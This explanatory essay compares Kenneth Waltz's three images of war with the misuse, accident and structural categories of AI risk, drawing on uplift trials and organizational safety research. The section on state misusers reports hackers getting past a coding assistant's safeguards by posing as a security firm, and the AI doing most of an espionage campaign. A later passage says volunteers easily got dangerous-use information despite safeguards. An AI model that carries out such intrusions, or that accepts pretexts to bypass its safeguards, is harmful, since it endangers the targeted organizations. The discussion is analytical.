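# Waltz's three images of the causes of war and their counterparts in AI risk

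## What are the three images of war and the three sources of AI risk?

In *Man, the State, and War*, a standard text of international relations, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959) sorted theories about the causes of war by where they place the main cause: in human beings, in the internal make-up of states, or in the system that states form together. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that researchers sorted the dangers of artificial intelligence into misuse and accident, and argued for a third category, structure.

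The two schemes seem to line up. Misuse starts with a person, accidents seem to start in careless organizations, and structural risk seems to start in the environment everyone shares. If the match is real, people who work on AI risk can draw on decades of argument about Waltz, including his warnings about remedies that address one cause and ignore the others. Those arguments will mislead them if the schemes are similar only in form.

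### Waltz's question and his three answers

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood had suggested understanding philosophers by finding the questions they were trying to answer. Waltz took this advice and looked at how political thinkers over several centuries had answered one question, "Where are the major causes of war?" Their answers contradicted one another, but he thought he could order them under three headings: within man, within the structure of the separate states, and within the state system. He called each of these an "image" of international relations.

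In the first image, the main causes of war are human nature and behavior. On this view, wars come from selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity, and other causes are secondary. Waltz found this view in St. Augustine, the poet John Milton and Jonathan Swift. Swift held that the same principle moves a jilted bully to break windows and a prince to raise armies. If Swift was right, Waltz observed, the reasons princes give for their wars are rationalizations, and studying other causes, such as economic ones, may be interesting but matters little.

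In the second image, war results from how states are organized internally, both politically and economically. Good states would live at peace with one another on this view, but its proponents disagree about what makes a state good. Richard Cobden, a nineteenth-century British politician, blamed war on despotism and expected self-governing peoples to restrain any government that wanted to fight, while many socialists blamed capitalism.

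Waltz drew the third image mainly from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A state that wants peace may still have to consider attacking first, because if it lets a favorable moment pass, a rival may attack later from a stronger position. This can happen even if nobody is wicked and both states are well governed, because they have no one above them to turn to. Waltz called this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of an authority above the actors that can protect them and enforce agreements among them. States in anarchy still trade and sign treaties, so the word does not mean chaos. Waltz granted that anarchy, though it often produces monstrous behavior, had so far not made life impossible.

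Waltz did not think any one image was enough to explain war, and in his last chapter he combined the three by distinguishing two kinds of cause. An efficient cause is the immediate motive or act that brings about a particular war, such as one state's desire for something another state has. A permissive cause is a background condition that allows such motives to lead to war, and Waltz's example is anarchy.

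Waltz defined each image only by where it locates the cause of war, and he expected people who share an image to disagree about nearly everything else, including how hopeful to be and which policies to support. He put both Milton and President Eisenhower in the first image because both looked for the cause in human minds. Milton was a pessimist who thought human folly would go on producing misery forever, but Eisenhower told an audience in 1954 that mothers could serve peace by teaching their children to understand the homes and hopes of children in other countries. Cobden and Woodrow Wilson both traced war to undemocratic government. Wilson concluded that democracies had a moral duty to help reform other states, while Cobden thought such interference unjustifiable.

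Of the three images, the third has the most dissimilar adherents. World federalists and realists, the practitioners of what Waltz calls *Realpolitik*, both trace war to the absence of government among states, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Federalists want to set up a world government, while realists think each state must look to its own power. The same caution ought to apply to AI, though Waltz never drew that inference. A person's call for an AI treaty doesn't by itself show where they think the danger comes from.

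Waltz doubted that historians could settle which image is right by looking harder at the evidence, and his example was the First World War. Most English liberals of the time blamed the militarist and authoritarian character of the German state. One liberal, G. Lowes Dickinson, instead blamed the international system, which he thought often forced leaders to act with little regard for ordinary morality. Liberals and socialists attacked him for it. Both sides had the same facts, but each filtered them through a prior idea of how they fit together. Waltz thought a fact that didn't fit might lead someone to change the filter, but it might also lead them to filter more ingeniously.

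### Why "images" and not "levels"

Waltz devised the scheme while studying for an exam. In a preface to the 2001 edition, he recalled preparing for an oral examination as a graduate student at Columbia University in the spring of 1951. He had arranged to be examined on a few topics in international relations, but his examiner fell ill and the replacement, William T. R. Fox, insisted that he cover the whole field. Waltz and his wife gathered every book they could find on power in international politics, and he was puzzled that writers on the same subject kept reaching contradictory conclusions. To make sense of them, he sorted the books into what he then thought of as three "levels of analysis".

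Waltz's wife persuaded him to replace the word "levels" with "image", which he thought was more accurate for two reasons. First, people who think in terms of levels easily assume that they can choose whichever level suits the subject or their own fancy. Second, nobody can see international politics directly, so a theorist has to form a picture of it, leaving some things out to concentrate on those that seem fundamental.

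A level of analysis is a place where an analyst may choose to look, whereas someone who holds an image makes a disputable claim about where the main causes are. Anyone comparing the images with AI risk therefore has to ask whether "misuse", "accident" and "structure" are also claims about main causes or just labels for different kinds of event.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Their examples are fake video and audio made for political disruption or fraud, and cheap drones that can find their own targets and serve as flying bombs. Because "unethically" is broader than "maliciously", the definition also covers users who are only callous or greedy.

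Accident risk, in their account, is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Researchers who worry about accidents try to make systems interpretable, so that people can partly understand what an algorithm is doing, and robust, so that a novel situation does not lead to catastrophic failure. The definition concerns a machine's behavior and does not mention companies, laboratories or governments, which makes it harder to match accidents with badly organized states.

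Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both headings but objected that they "tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too. Governments and companies write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology, and punish the culprits, without examining the earlier steps, where intervention might do more.

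They used railways to illustrate what those earlier links might look like. On one prominent reading of 1914, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking train schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis in which most parties acted defensively into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed, so a list of misuses and accidents would not include them.

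This sort of harm is called structural risk. It arises from how AI changes decision-makers' incentives and surroundings, or from how those incentives and surroundings shape the AI that people build. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished it from misuse and accidents by imagining a change to one agent. Removing a malicious user's motive or access would make misuse less likely, and a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would make an accident less likely. In many situations, though, changing any single agent would leave the level of risk much the same. They compared this with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

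*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, uses the same test. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. It lists four risk areas instead of three because it replaces "accident" with mistakes, where the system does harm without realizing it, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intention.

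### Did the AI scheme come from Waltz?

Several facts suggest that it did. When the 2019 article appeared, Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, had studied honor and reputation as motives for war, as well as the liberal peace, the idea that liberal states seldom fight one another. Waltz questioned a closely related idea in his longest chapter. Given their backgrounds, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had very probably come across the three images. They also write that countries, unlike companies within one country, lack an overarching legitimate authority that could help put good rules into effect. This is essentially Waltz's third image, though they don't call it that. Their word "structure" also recalls Waltz, who by his own account later used it for what *Man, the State, and War* calls the state system.

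In the book, Waltz made a similar complaint about the last step. He criticized the writer A. A. Milne for tracing the ten million deaths of the First World War to Austria-Hungary's wish to avenge a single archduke. Waltz replied that the immediate causes of wars are often trivial and seldom explain enough.

These are only resemblances, and the text of the article names neither Waltz nor his images. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain their choice of word by appealing to a much more general contrast in social science, between structure (the situation people face) and agency (what individual people do). That contrast has two terms, and misuse and accident both fall under agency. One could answer that Waltz also groups his first two images together, since he places the immediate causes of war in them and the framework in the third. But much social theory separates actors from their circumstances, so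 someone could draw that distinction without having read Waltz.

The history of the AI terms is stronger evidence against a derivation from Waltz. He devised his three headings together, whereas the AI scheme developed piece by piece. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a machine learning paper, had already defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that can emerge, for instance, when designers specify the wrong objective. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage and others for misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article for structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank Brundage, among other colleagues, for contributing to their ideas, which documents a link between their article and earlier work on AI misuse. Their article also describes the division into misuse and accident as a prevailing approach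 at the time, so Waltz could have supplied at most the third heading.

Later writers do not link the three sources of AI risk to Waltz either. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, takes many of its points from a talk by Zwetsloot and does not mention Waltz. Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) credits the idea of structural risk to Zwetsloot and Dafoe and develops it with tools from the study of complex systems, but does not cite Waltz. *How could AI governance go wrong?*, an introductory talk given in Cambridge in February 2022, presented the three sources without giving their origin. It illustrated them with three pictures: paper clips for accidents (after a thought experiment about a machine that pursues making paper clips regardless of the consequences), very bad men for misuse, and nuclear war for structural risk.

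Clarke and Whittlestone have a worry close to the one behind Waltz's change of terms. They insist that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, and only secondarily, if at all, a category of risks. They had confused themselves by asking where the category ended, especially when an apparent accident had causes in the developer's incentives. Waltz and his wife disliked "levels" for a different reason, but both pairs sensed that a name can lead people to treat a way of explaining things as a category for sorting them.

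Zwetsloot and Dafoe most likely drew on a general education in political science that included Waltz. Nothing in these texts documents a more specific influence. If evidence of one turned up, it would concern the idea of structure, and would not show that anyone had matched misuse with human nature or accidents with badly organized states. Those matches come from comparing the two schemes, so each has to be justified on its merits.

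| Waltz's image | Proposed counterpart in AI risk | Hypothesis to test |
|---|---|---|
| First: the main causes of war lie in human nature and behavior | Misuse risk | Harm from misuse has its main cause in the character of the people who use AI |
| Second: the main causes lie in the internal organization of states | Accident risk | AI systems behave in unintended ways mainly because their developers are badly organized |
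| Third: the main causes lie in a system of states with no authority above it | Structural risk | Harmful pressures on decision-makers arise mainly because no authority stands above them |

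## Is misuse the counterpart of human nature?

There would be no misuse of AI if the people responsible didn't want something, so the natural place to look for a counterpart is Waltz's first image, which traces war to the faults of human beings. But Waltz spent much of his two chapters on the first image showing how little it explains, and some of his objections also apply to explaining misuse this way.

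### Pessimists and reformers

Waltz divided the adherents of the first image into pessimists, who think the human flaw is permanent, and optimists, who think people can overcome it. Among the pessimists, St. Augustine held that original sin had damaged both reason and will, and he traced quarrels, robberies, murders and wars to the same misdirected love. Spinoza reached a similar conclusion without the theology. He reasoned that every act aims at self-preservation, and that a rational person would see how much his preservation depends on other people's help. Perfectly rational people would therefore live in harmony and need no government. But he thought actual people follow their passions, and that anyone who expected otherwise was dreaming.

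Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote about international politics, located the fault in pride. He thought people know they are limited but try to make themselves absolutely secure anyway. He also thought every technical advance could be used for evil as well as good, because the same tools that protect people from cold and hunger allow some of them to enslave or destroy others. Researchers who worry about AI misuse make a similar point when they stress that the technology is "dual-use", as Zwetsloot and Dafoe report, though they don't derive it from a universal sin.

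The optimists shared this diagnosis but hoped that people could be changed. Waltz gave a chapter to the modern optimists, mid-twentieth-century psychologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists who believed that science could find out what makes people warlike and then change it. Some of their proposals were odd. The psychologist Gordon Allport wanted United Nations delegates to pass through a nursery-school playground on the way to their meetings. James Miller, another psychologist, thought it might help peace to plant a thousand social scientists in the Soviet Union, disguised as Russians, to sample public opinion. William Borberg, a Danish diplomat, asked mental-health experts to identify leaders unfit for power and to use every scientific means to stop them from keeping it.

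Waltz asked how long it would take to remake a people's character and who would do it. The work takes generations, and nobody had the authority to do it in every country at once. If a new Hitler slipped through another country's psychological screening, the experts could do little about him short of assassination or a preventive war. Many of the reformers assumed that governments were already willing to cooperate, or that a world government already existed, so their methods would work only once the problem they were meant to solve was gone.

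Waltz had a higher opinion of E. F. M. Durbin, a British economist who traced war to the aggressiveness of individuals but saw that a new kind of emotional education would take too long to help. Durbin wanted to restrain aggressors by force in the meantime, and he admitted that this treated a symptom.

### Why was there peace in 1910?

Waltz's main objection to the first image is that human nature did not change between 1910 and 1914, so it can't explain why Europe was at peace in one year and at war in the other. Human nature may in some sense have caused the war, but by the same reasoning it also caused the peace. Waltz thought that looking for causes means trying to account for differences, so the explanation has to lie in the many things that did change in those four years. He compared the appeal to human nature with a runner's explanation that he lost a race because he ran too slowly.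 The explanation is correct, but it would be more useful to ask how he trained and how well he slept.

Waltz also doubted that evidence could settle whether people are bad. Rapes and murders suggest that they are, but there are also acts of charity and self-sacrifice to weigh against them. Someone determined to think well of people can even marvel that there is so little crime, given the conditions they live in.

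The argument about 1910 has a limit. It shows that a constant human nature can't explain why war comes when it does, but it doesn't show that there would be wars without it. Waltz accepted this. He agreed that wars would not exist if human nature were different, and he credited the pessimists with a useful warning against expecting too much from any political arrangement. (The argument also seems to count against anarchy, since Europe's states had no government above them in 1910 either.)

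The pessimists' own remedies support Waltz. Spinoza blamed violence on passion, yet he proposed to cure violence inside a country by setting up a state that could keep order. Waltz pointed out that this left passion, the supposed cause, alone and changed the environment in which it operates. He called this both the great inconsistency of Spinoza's system and its saving grace. Similarly, Niebuhr derived one maxim from sin, not to expect too much, but based his practical advice on what he called secondary causes, such as how governments organize power and how rival groups check one another.

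### What misuse shares with the first image

Misuse most closely resembles the first image in how it begins, with a person's intentions. Suppose two people have the same voice-cloning program. One uses it to give a patient back her voice after surgery, and the other uses it to impersonate a bank's customers. Because the program is the same in both cases, the difference in their intentions explains why only one of them commits fraud.

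Waltz's objection to human nature as a cause of war is weaker against malice as a cause of misuse, because malice varies from one person to the next. Augustine and Niebuhr blamed war on a flaw that everybody shares, and Waltz objects that such a flaw can't explain why war broke out in 1914 but not in 1910. Blaming misuse on a malicious few is closer to Borberg's worry about unfit leaders.

The remedies that Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate with misuse, which work on a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, match less well. Persuading someone to give up a harmful aim reforms the person, as the optimists hoped to do, but deterrence does not. A law that threatens fraudsters with prison changes what they can expect to gain without trying to make them less greedy. Denying access does even less to the person. If a laboratory has its research reviewed before publication to keep dangerous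 methods from spreading, the people who wanted those methods still want them.

Deterrence and denial of access are cures of Spinoza's kind, since they change people's surroundings, not human nature. Some of the reformers would have called them superficial. Alexander Leighton, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, wanted societies to stop concentrating on trapping rats and deal with the conditions that breed them. Waltz answered with the example of the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, who had to design a hotel for a region with frequent earthquakes and didn't insist that the earthquakes be eliminated first. Restrictions on dangerous AI tools follow the same logic, because nobody knows how to eliminate the malice that makes them necessary.

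So a person can, without contradiction, believe that misuse begins in bad intentions and still make no effort to improve anyone, which is roughly the pessimists' position.

### The careless engineer

The first image is also wider than misuse. Waltz lists stupidity among the human failings behind war, and some of the optimists blamed war entirely on ignorance. The poet Henry Wadsworth Longfellow wrote that the world would need no arsenals if it spent half of what it gives to camps and courts on freeing the human mind from error. Waltz doesn't mention carelessness, but he defines the first image in terms of human nature and behavior in general, which includes carelessness.

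If an engineer skips a safety test because it is tedious, and the system later fails and injures someone, the AI scheme classes this as an accident, because nobody intended the system to behave as it did. Waltz's scheme places it in the first image, at least if the engineer's employer gave him no reason to hurry, because the cause is a human failing. The remedy also fits the first image. The patience, competence and caution that Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention are personal qualities, and cultivating them improves people in a more literal sense than deterring or excluding people does.

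It seems better to accept that the first image covers both misuse and accident. Narrowing it to malice would preserve the pairing with misuse, but it would exclude many of the people in Waltz's chapters, including Longfellow, and wars that begin in stupidity would belong to no image.

### When the misuser may be a state

Some misusers work in groups or on behalf of others. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI system did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The hackers got around the system's safeguards partly by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security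 firm.

Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it published little of the technical evidence outsiders would need to check this. The attribution may well be right, but it is not an established fact.

If it is right, it is not obvious whose character caused the harm. As Waltz explains the first image, saying that a state "acts" is shorthand for saying that people in it act, just as "the pot boils" means that the water in it boils. On this view, only the officials and the hackers acted, so the cause still lies in them. But they need not have been unusually wicked to carry out the campaign. They may have regarded it as a job, and if one of them had quit on principle, their superiors could have hired someone else.

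Waltz thought Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist and another of his pessimists, failed to separate two explanations of the struggle for power. One was that people are born wanting power. The other was that people want scarce things, and struggle for power because no authority limits the means their competitors can use. Both explanations lead to the same policies, so it is easy to miss that they place the cause in different images. The second explanation requires no inborn lust for power and belongs to the third image. It fits an intelligence agency that steals secrets because it expects its rivals to do the same. If a government spied mainly to satisfy a powerful industry at home, the second image would explain the spying better.

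All of these cases would count as misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, at least for anyone who thinks the spying is unethical. But calling an episode misuse only describes how somebody used an AI system. It doesn't specify where the main cause lies, which is the one thing an image has to do.

### More access with the same malice

Malice probably changes slowly, but access to a capable tool can change within months. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people want to cause a certain kind of serious harm, 1 percent of them can get the tool they need, and 1 percent of those succeed. The expected number of harms is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If access then widens to 10 percent while malice and the success rate stay the same, the expected number rises to 10.

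| Invented case | Ill-intentioned people | Share with access | Share of those who succeed | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% (100 people) | 1% | 1 |
| Wider access | 10,000 | 10% (1,000 people) | 1% | 10 |
| Wider access, less malice | 1,000 | 10% (100 people) | 1% | 1 |

These numbers illustrate the argument about 1910 and 1914. Human nature is the same in the first two rows, so it can't explain the difference between them. The last row shows that moral reform would have to lead nine out of ten ill-intentioned people to give up their aims to make up for the wider access.

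Malice still matters in this example. Expected harm multiplies the number of ill-intentioned people by their access, so halving either one halves the harm, and without malice there would be no harm of this kind. The example also depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong.

One assumption is that the newcomers are as able as the people who had access before. Anyone who obtained the tool while it was scarce was probably determined and resourceful. If the 900 newcomers succeed only one time in a thousand, they add 0.9 expected harms, and the total is 1.9 instead of ten. The other assumption is that the number of ill-intentioned people stays fixed. An easy crime may tempt people who would never have planned a difficult one, and then the total would be higher than ten. In that case malice would depend partly on circumstances. Waltz noticed that Augustine and Spinoza had already partly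 conceded this, since both observed that people behave much better under a government than without one.

Whether the user's character is the main cause of harm from misuse therefore depends on what is being compared. Character can explain why one person with access to AI does harm and another doesn't. But if harm from misuse rose sharply over five years, wider access or more capable tools would be a likelier explanation than a decline in morals.

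### How much does AI add to a novice's chances?

AI may also raise the share of people who succeed once they have access. Researchers call this "uplift" and have studied it most closely in biology, where they fear that AI could help untrained people make dangerous organisms. The experiments use ordinary volunteers because nobody can run them with real attackers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with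 the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received instructions on how to do the tasks.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

The LLMs may still have helped, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. Given the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the results of all the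 tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with LLMs. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the LLMs may have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it somewhat.

In the invented example, a factor of 1.42 would raise one expected harm to about 1.4, a much smaller increase than tenfold access would cause. But the comparison is loose, because the volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they carried out the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attacker would face those difficulties, and AI might be more or less helpful with them than with the tasks in the trial.

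Between the second week and the eighth, participants without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while those with LLMs became less convinced that they did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading, and that novices often can't tell when an LLM's answer is wrong.

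The outcome surprised people who follow the subject. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey that asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The forecast that Hong and colleagues cite was 12 percent success without LLMs and 27 percent with them. One of the trial's organizers, writing for the AI evaluation research organization METR (2026), says that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk afterwards.

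The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores for comparison. The LLMs alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

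The two results are compatible, since someone can know how a laboratory procedure is done and still be unable to do it. Earlier studies fit this pattern reasonably well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists a laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a controlled trial of two 2025 models, which reported uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70. An OpenAI trial from 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild effect that was not statistically significant.

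Zhang and colleagues also report that nearly 90 percent of their participants said they had little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. If that was true of volunteers, a developer who relied on those safeguards in mid-2025 was probably keeping little of this information from ill-intentioned users.

All this evidence is getting old. The models in both the laboratory trial and the computer-based study date from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The organizer writing for METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Users may also improve. Two in five people in the LLM group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, though doing so might have helped them find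 out what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also tested only novices, most of them undergraduates. Their results are a poor guide to what a state could do if it wanted to misuse AI, because a state can hire people who already have the skills. Whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons is a separate question. METR's author expects it to be much harder to study, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

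## Is accident the counterpart of the badly organized state?

An engineer who skips a safety test out of boredom fits the first image. But if his company rewards early releases and ignores people who ask for delays, a more careful engineer in the same job might skip the test too, so the company seems the more likely cause. This is the argument for pairing accidents with the second image, which traces war to how states are organized.

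### Why liberals expected self-governing peoples to be peaceful

The nineteenth-century liberals whom Waltz discusses believed that the real interests of nations do not conflict. Free trade gives a country most of what it could gain by conquest, without the expense of conquering and holding territory, so even the winner of a war ends up poorer than it needed to be. Liberals explained why governments kept fighting by arguing that rulers can gain from a war even when it hurts their country, because war gives them an excuse to raise taxes, enlarge the bureaucracy and tighten their control over citizens. John Bright, Cobden's political ally, complained in 1858 that since the revolution of 1688 England had been at war "with, for, and against every considerable nation in Europe", and that nobody had benefited except perhaps the great landowning families.

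If rulers start wars at other people's expense, the obvious cure is to give those people control. Waltz found two versions of this idea. Immanuel Kant wanted the people who would have to fight to decide whether to go to war, and he expected them to refuse more often than kings did. Jeremy Bentham relied on public opinion. He proposed an international court that could not enforce its rulings but would publish them throughout Europe, and he thought the resulting disapproval would make a defiant state comply. Woodrow Wilson also trusted public opinion, but he thought only democracies could be partners in keeping the peace, because autocracies would not keep their word. Some liberals expected the old governments to fall soon. In the early 1790s Thomas Paine predicted that monarchy and aristocracy would last no more than seven years in the enlightened countries of Europe.

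Waltz thought Bentham's court rested on a misunderstanding of domestic courts. A defendant who loses a lawsuit pays because the state can make him pay, and the state seldom has to use force because everyone knows that it can. Bentham's court would lack that power, which makes it a different kind of institution. Waltz also noticed that many liberals had come to accept that fair competition within a country needs a government to maintain it, but were slower to draw the same conclusion about competition among states.

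### The socialists in August 1914

For Marxists, a good state was a socialist one. Waltz called their theory the fullest development of the second image. Marxists held that the capitalist state serves one class at the expense of another, and that war is the outward form of this struggle. They expected socialism to abolish classes, then states, and war along with them.

Waltz found the theory ambiguous because, if socialism removes both capitalism and states, it is unclear which change brings peace. Marx and Engels never had to decide whether socialist states would get along, although Engels wrote in 1891 that a socialist France and a socialist Germany would have no quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine. But Tito's Yugoslavia and Stalin's Soviet Union, both communist, split in 1948.

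Before the First World War, the Second International, a federation of socialist parties, tried to turn the theory into a program for keeping the peace. Jean Jaurès in France and Keir Hardie in Britain argued that socialists could restrain even capitalist governments, if necessary by threatening a general strike and an insurrection. Most German socialists replied that capitalist states were bound to fight and the only hope was to hasten their end. The International put both views in the same resolutions. On August 4, 1914, the German party, its largest member, voted unanimously to fund the war, although some of the party's members had dissented in private. Socialist parties in the other countries at war also supported their governments.

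This failure counts against the hope that a well-organized opposition inside a state can restrain it once it seems threatened from outside. A rough equivalent in an AI company would be a safety team that argues against a launch and then approves it because a rival is about to launch first. The 1914 failure doesn't refute the claim that socialist states would be peaceful, since none existed then.

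### Would peace require perfect states?

Waltz's main objection to the second image applies to liberals and socialists alike. Even if nearly every state reformed itself, each would still have no higher authority to turn to, so it would have to consider whether all the others would stay reformed. In his 2001 preface, Waltz wrote that reliable peace under anarchy would require "the uniform and enduring perfection of all of them".

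An example with invented numbers shows why he set the standard so high. If each of twenty states has an independent 99 percent chance of getting through any given year without starting a war, the chance that all twenty do so for one year is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent. Over ten years, it falls to 0.99 to the two-hundredth power, or about 13 percent.

But the same arithmetic suggests that reform can be worthwhile even if it is far from perfect. If each state's yearly chance of starting a war falls from 1 percent to half a percent, the chance of ten peaceful years rises from 13 percent to 37 percent. Waltz could accept this, since he allowed that the liberal system might produce an approximation to peace, but he asked whether any state could safely rely on it.

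Defenders of the liberal view reply that democracies do seem to rely on it. Michael Doyle revived this argument in the 1980s by pointing out that liberal democracies hardly ever fight one another, though they are imperfect. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz reports that Jack Levy considered this pattern the closest thing to an empirical law in the study of international relations, and that Francis Fukuyama thought it had no exceptions. The political scientist Bruce Russett thought that enough democracies might partly supersede the effects of anarchy. He and others also compared pairs of states statistically and found less conflict between democracies, even after controlling for factors such as wealth and alliances.

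Waltz accepted that democracies rarely fight each other but doubted that democracy was the reason. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in the Sudan. Waltz endorsed Christopher Layne's argument that such crises ended without war because the rivals feared a third party, in this case Germany, and that their political systems had little to do with it. John Mueller suspected that other conditions produce both democracy and peace. Waltz added that powerful democracies can get their way without a war, as when the United States undermined Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, without openly using force.

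He also complained that the definition of a democracy shifts. Before 1914 some American scholars admired Germany as a modern democratic state, with wide suffrage, honest elections and a legislature that controlled spending. Once the war began, Germany's enemies decided that it had not been the right sort of democracy. If a country no longer counts as a democracy once it fights, no war can count against the thesis. This complaint has less force against researchers who fix their criteria before they count wars. The doubt about causes is harder to answer, because twentieth-century democracies also shared enemies and often a powerful ally.

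Even if the thesis is right, it covers only relations among democracies. Doyle himself found that democracies fight at least their share of wars against other kinds of state. Waltz pointed out that they sometimes do so to make the other side democratic. He was not sure that the spread of democracy would reduce the total amount of war.

### A developer in place of the state

Pairing accidents with Waltz's second image means replacing the state with the AI developer, and the type of regime with the developer's safety culture. Safety culture is the set of habits that lead people in an organization to treat safety as one of its goals or as an obstacle to their work. It includes whether they can report a problem without being punished. The hypothesis is then that AI systems misbehave mainly because of how their developers run themselves.

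Accidents with other technologies partly support this, because bad organizations have caused disasters even without pressure from competitors. In January 1986, long after the race to the Moon, managers went ahead with a launch of the space shuttle Challenger that engineers had warned against, and the shuttle broke apart. Three months later, a poorly prepared night crew at Chernobyl, a state-run power station, mishandled a safety test and destroyed a reactor. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, which killed at least 66 people, is a less clear example. Poor maintenance and a procedural failure caused it, and the plant had no commercial rivals, but the plant was part of a military program directed against other states.

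Social scientists disagree about how much a good culture can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow was pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered an indicator light, and the operators didn't realize that an important valve was closed. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department can usually wait. A nuclear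 plant has both properties. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow gave two reasons why better management would not solve the problem. Tight coupling requires strict central control, while complex interactions require operators who are free to improvise, and he thought an organization could not fully provide both. Extra safety devices also add parts that can interact with the existing ones in unexpected ways.

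A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organizations that ran hazardous systems with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. These organizations trained heavily, had a great deal of backup and were preoccupied with small errors. The group also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. A carrier normally has a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations.

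The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because no American weapon had ever detonated by accident and no false alarm had started a war. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the planes by driving onto the runway. The alarm that was supposed to protect the weapons had created the danger. Sagan also found that commands often failed to learn from such incidents, partly because people hid or explained away their own mistakes.

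Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fit the record better. His evidence only partly supports that conclusion, because the catastrophe never happened, and an admirer of the Air Force could credit its precautions for that.

Sagan later brought the argument to a debate with Waltz, published in 1995. He warned that the armed forces of new nuclear states would be prone to accidents whatever their governments wanted. Waltz replied that any government with nuclear weapons has very strong reasons to take care of them. He was, in effect, doubting an explanation based on what happens inside the state, much as he had doubted the liberals in 1959.

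### The testing incidents of 2026

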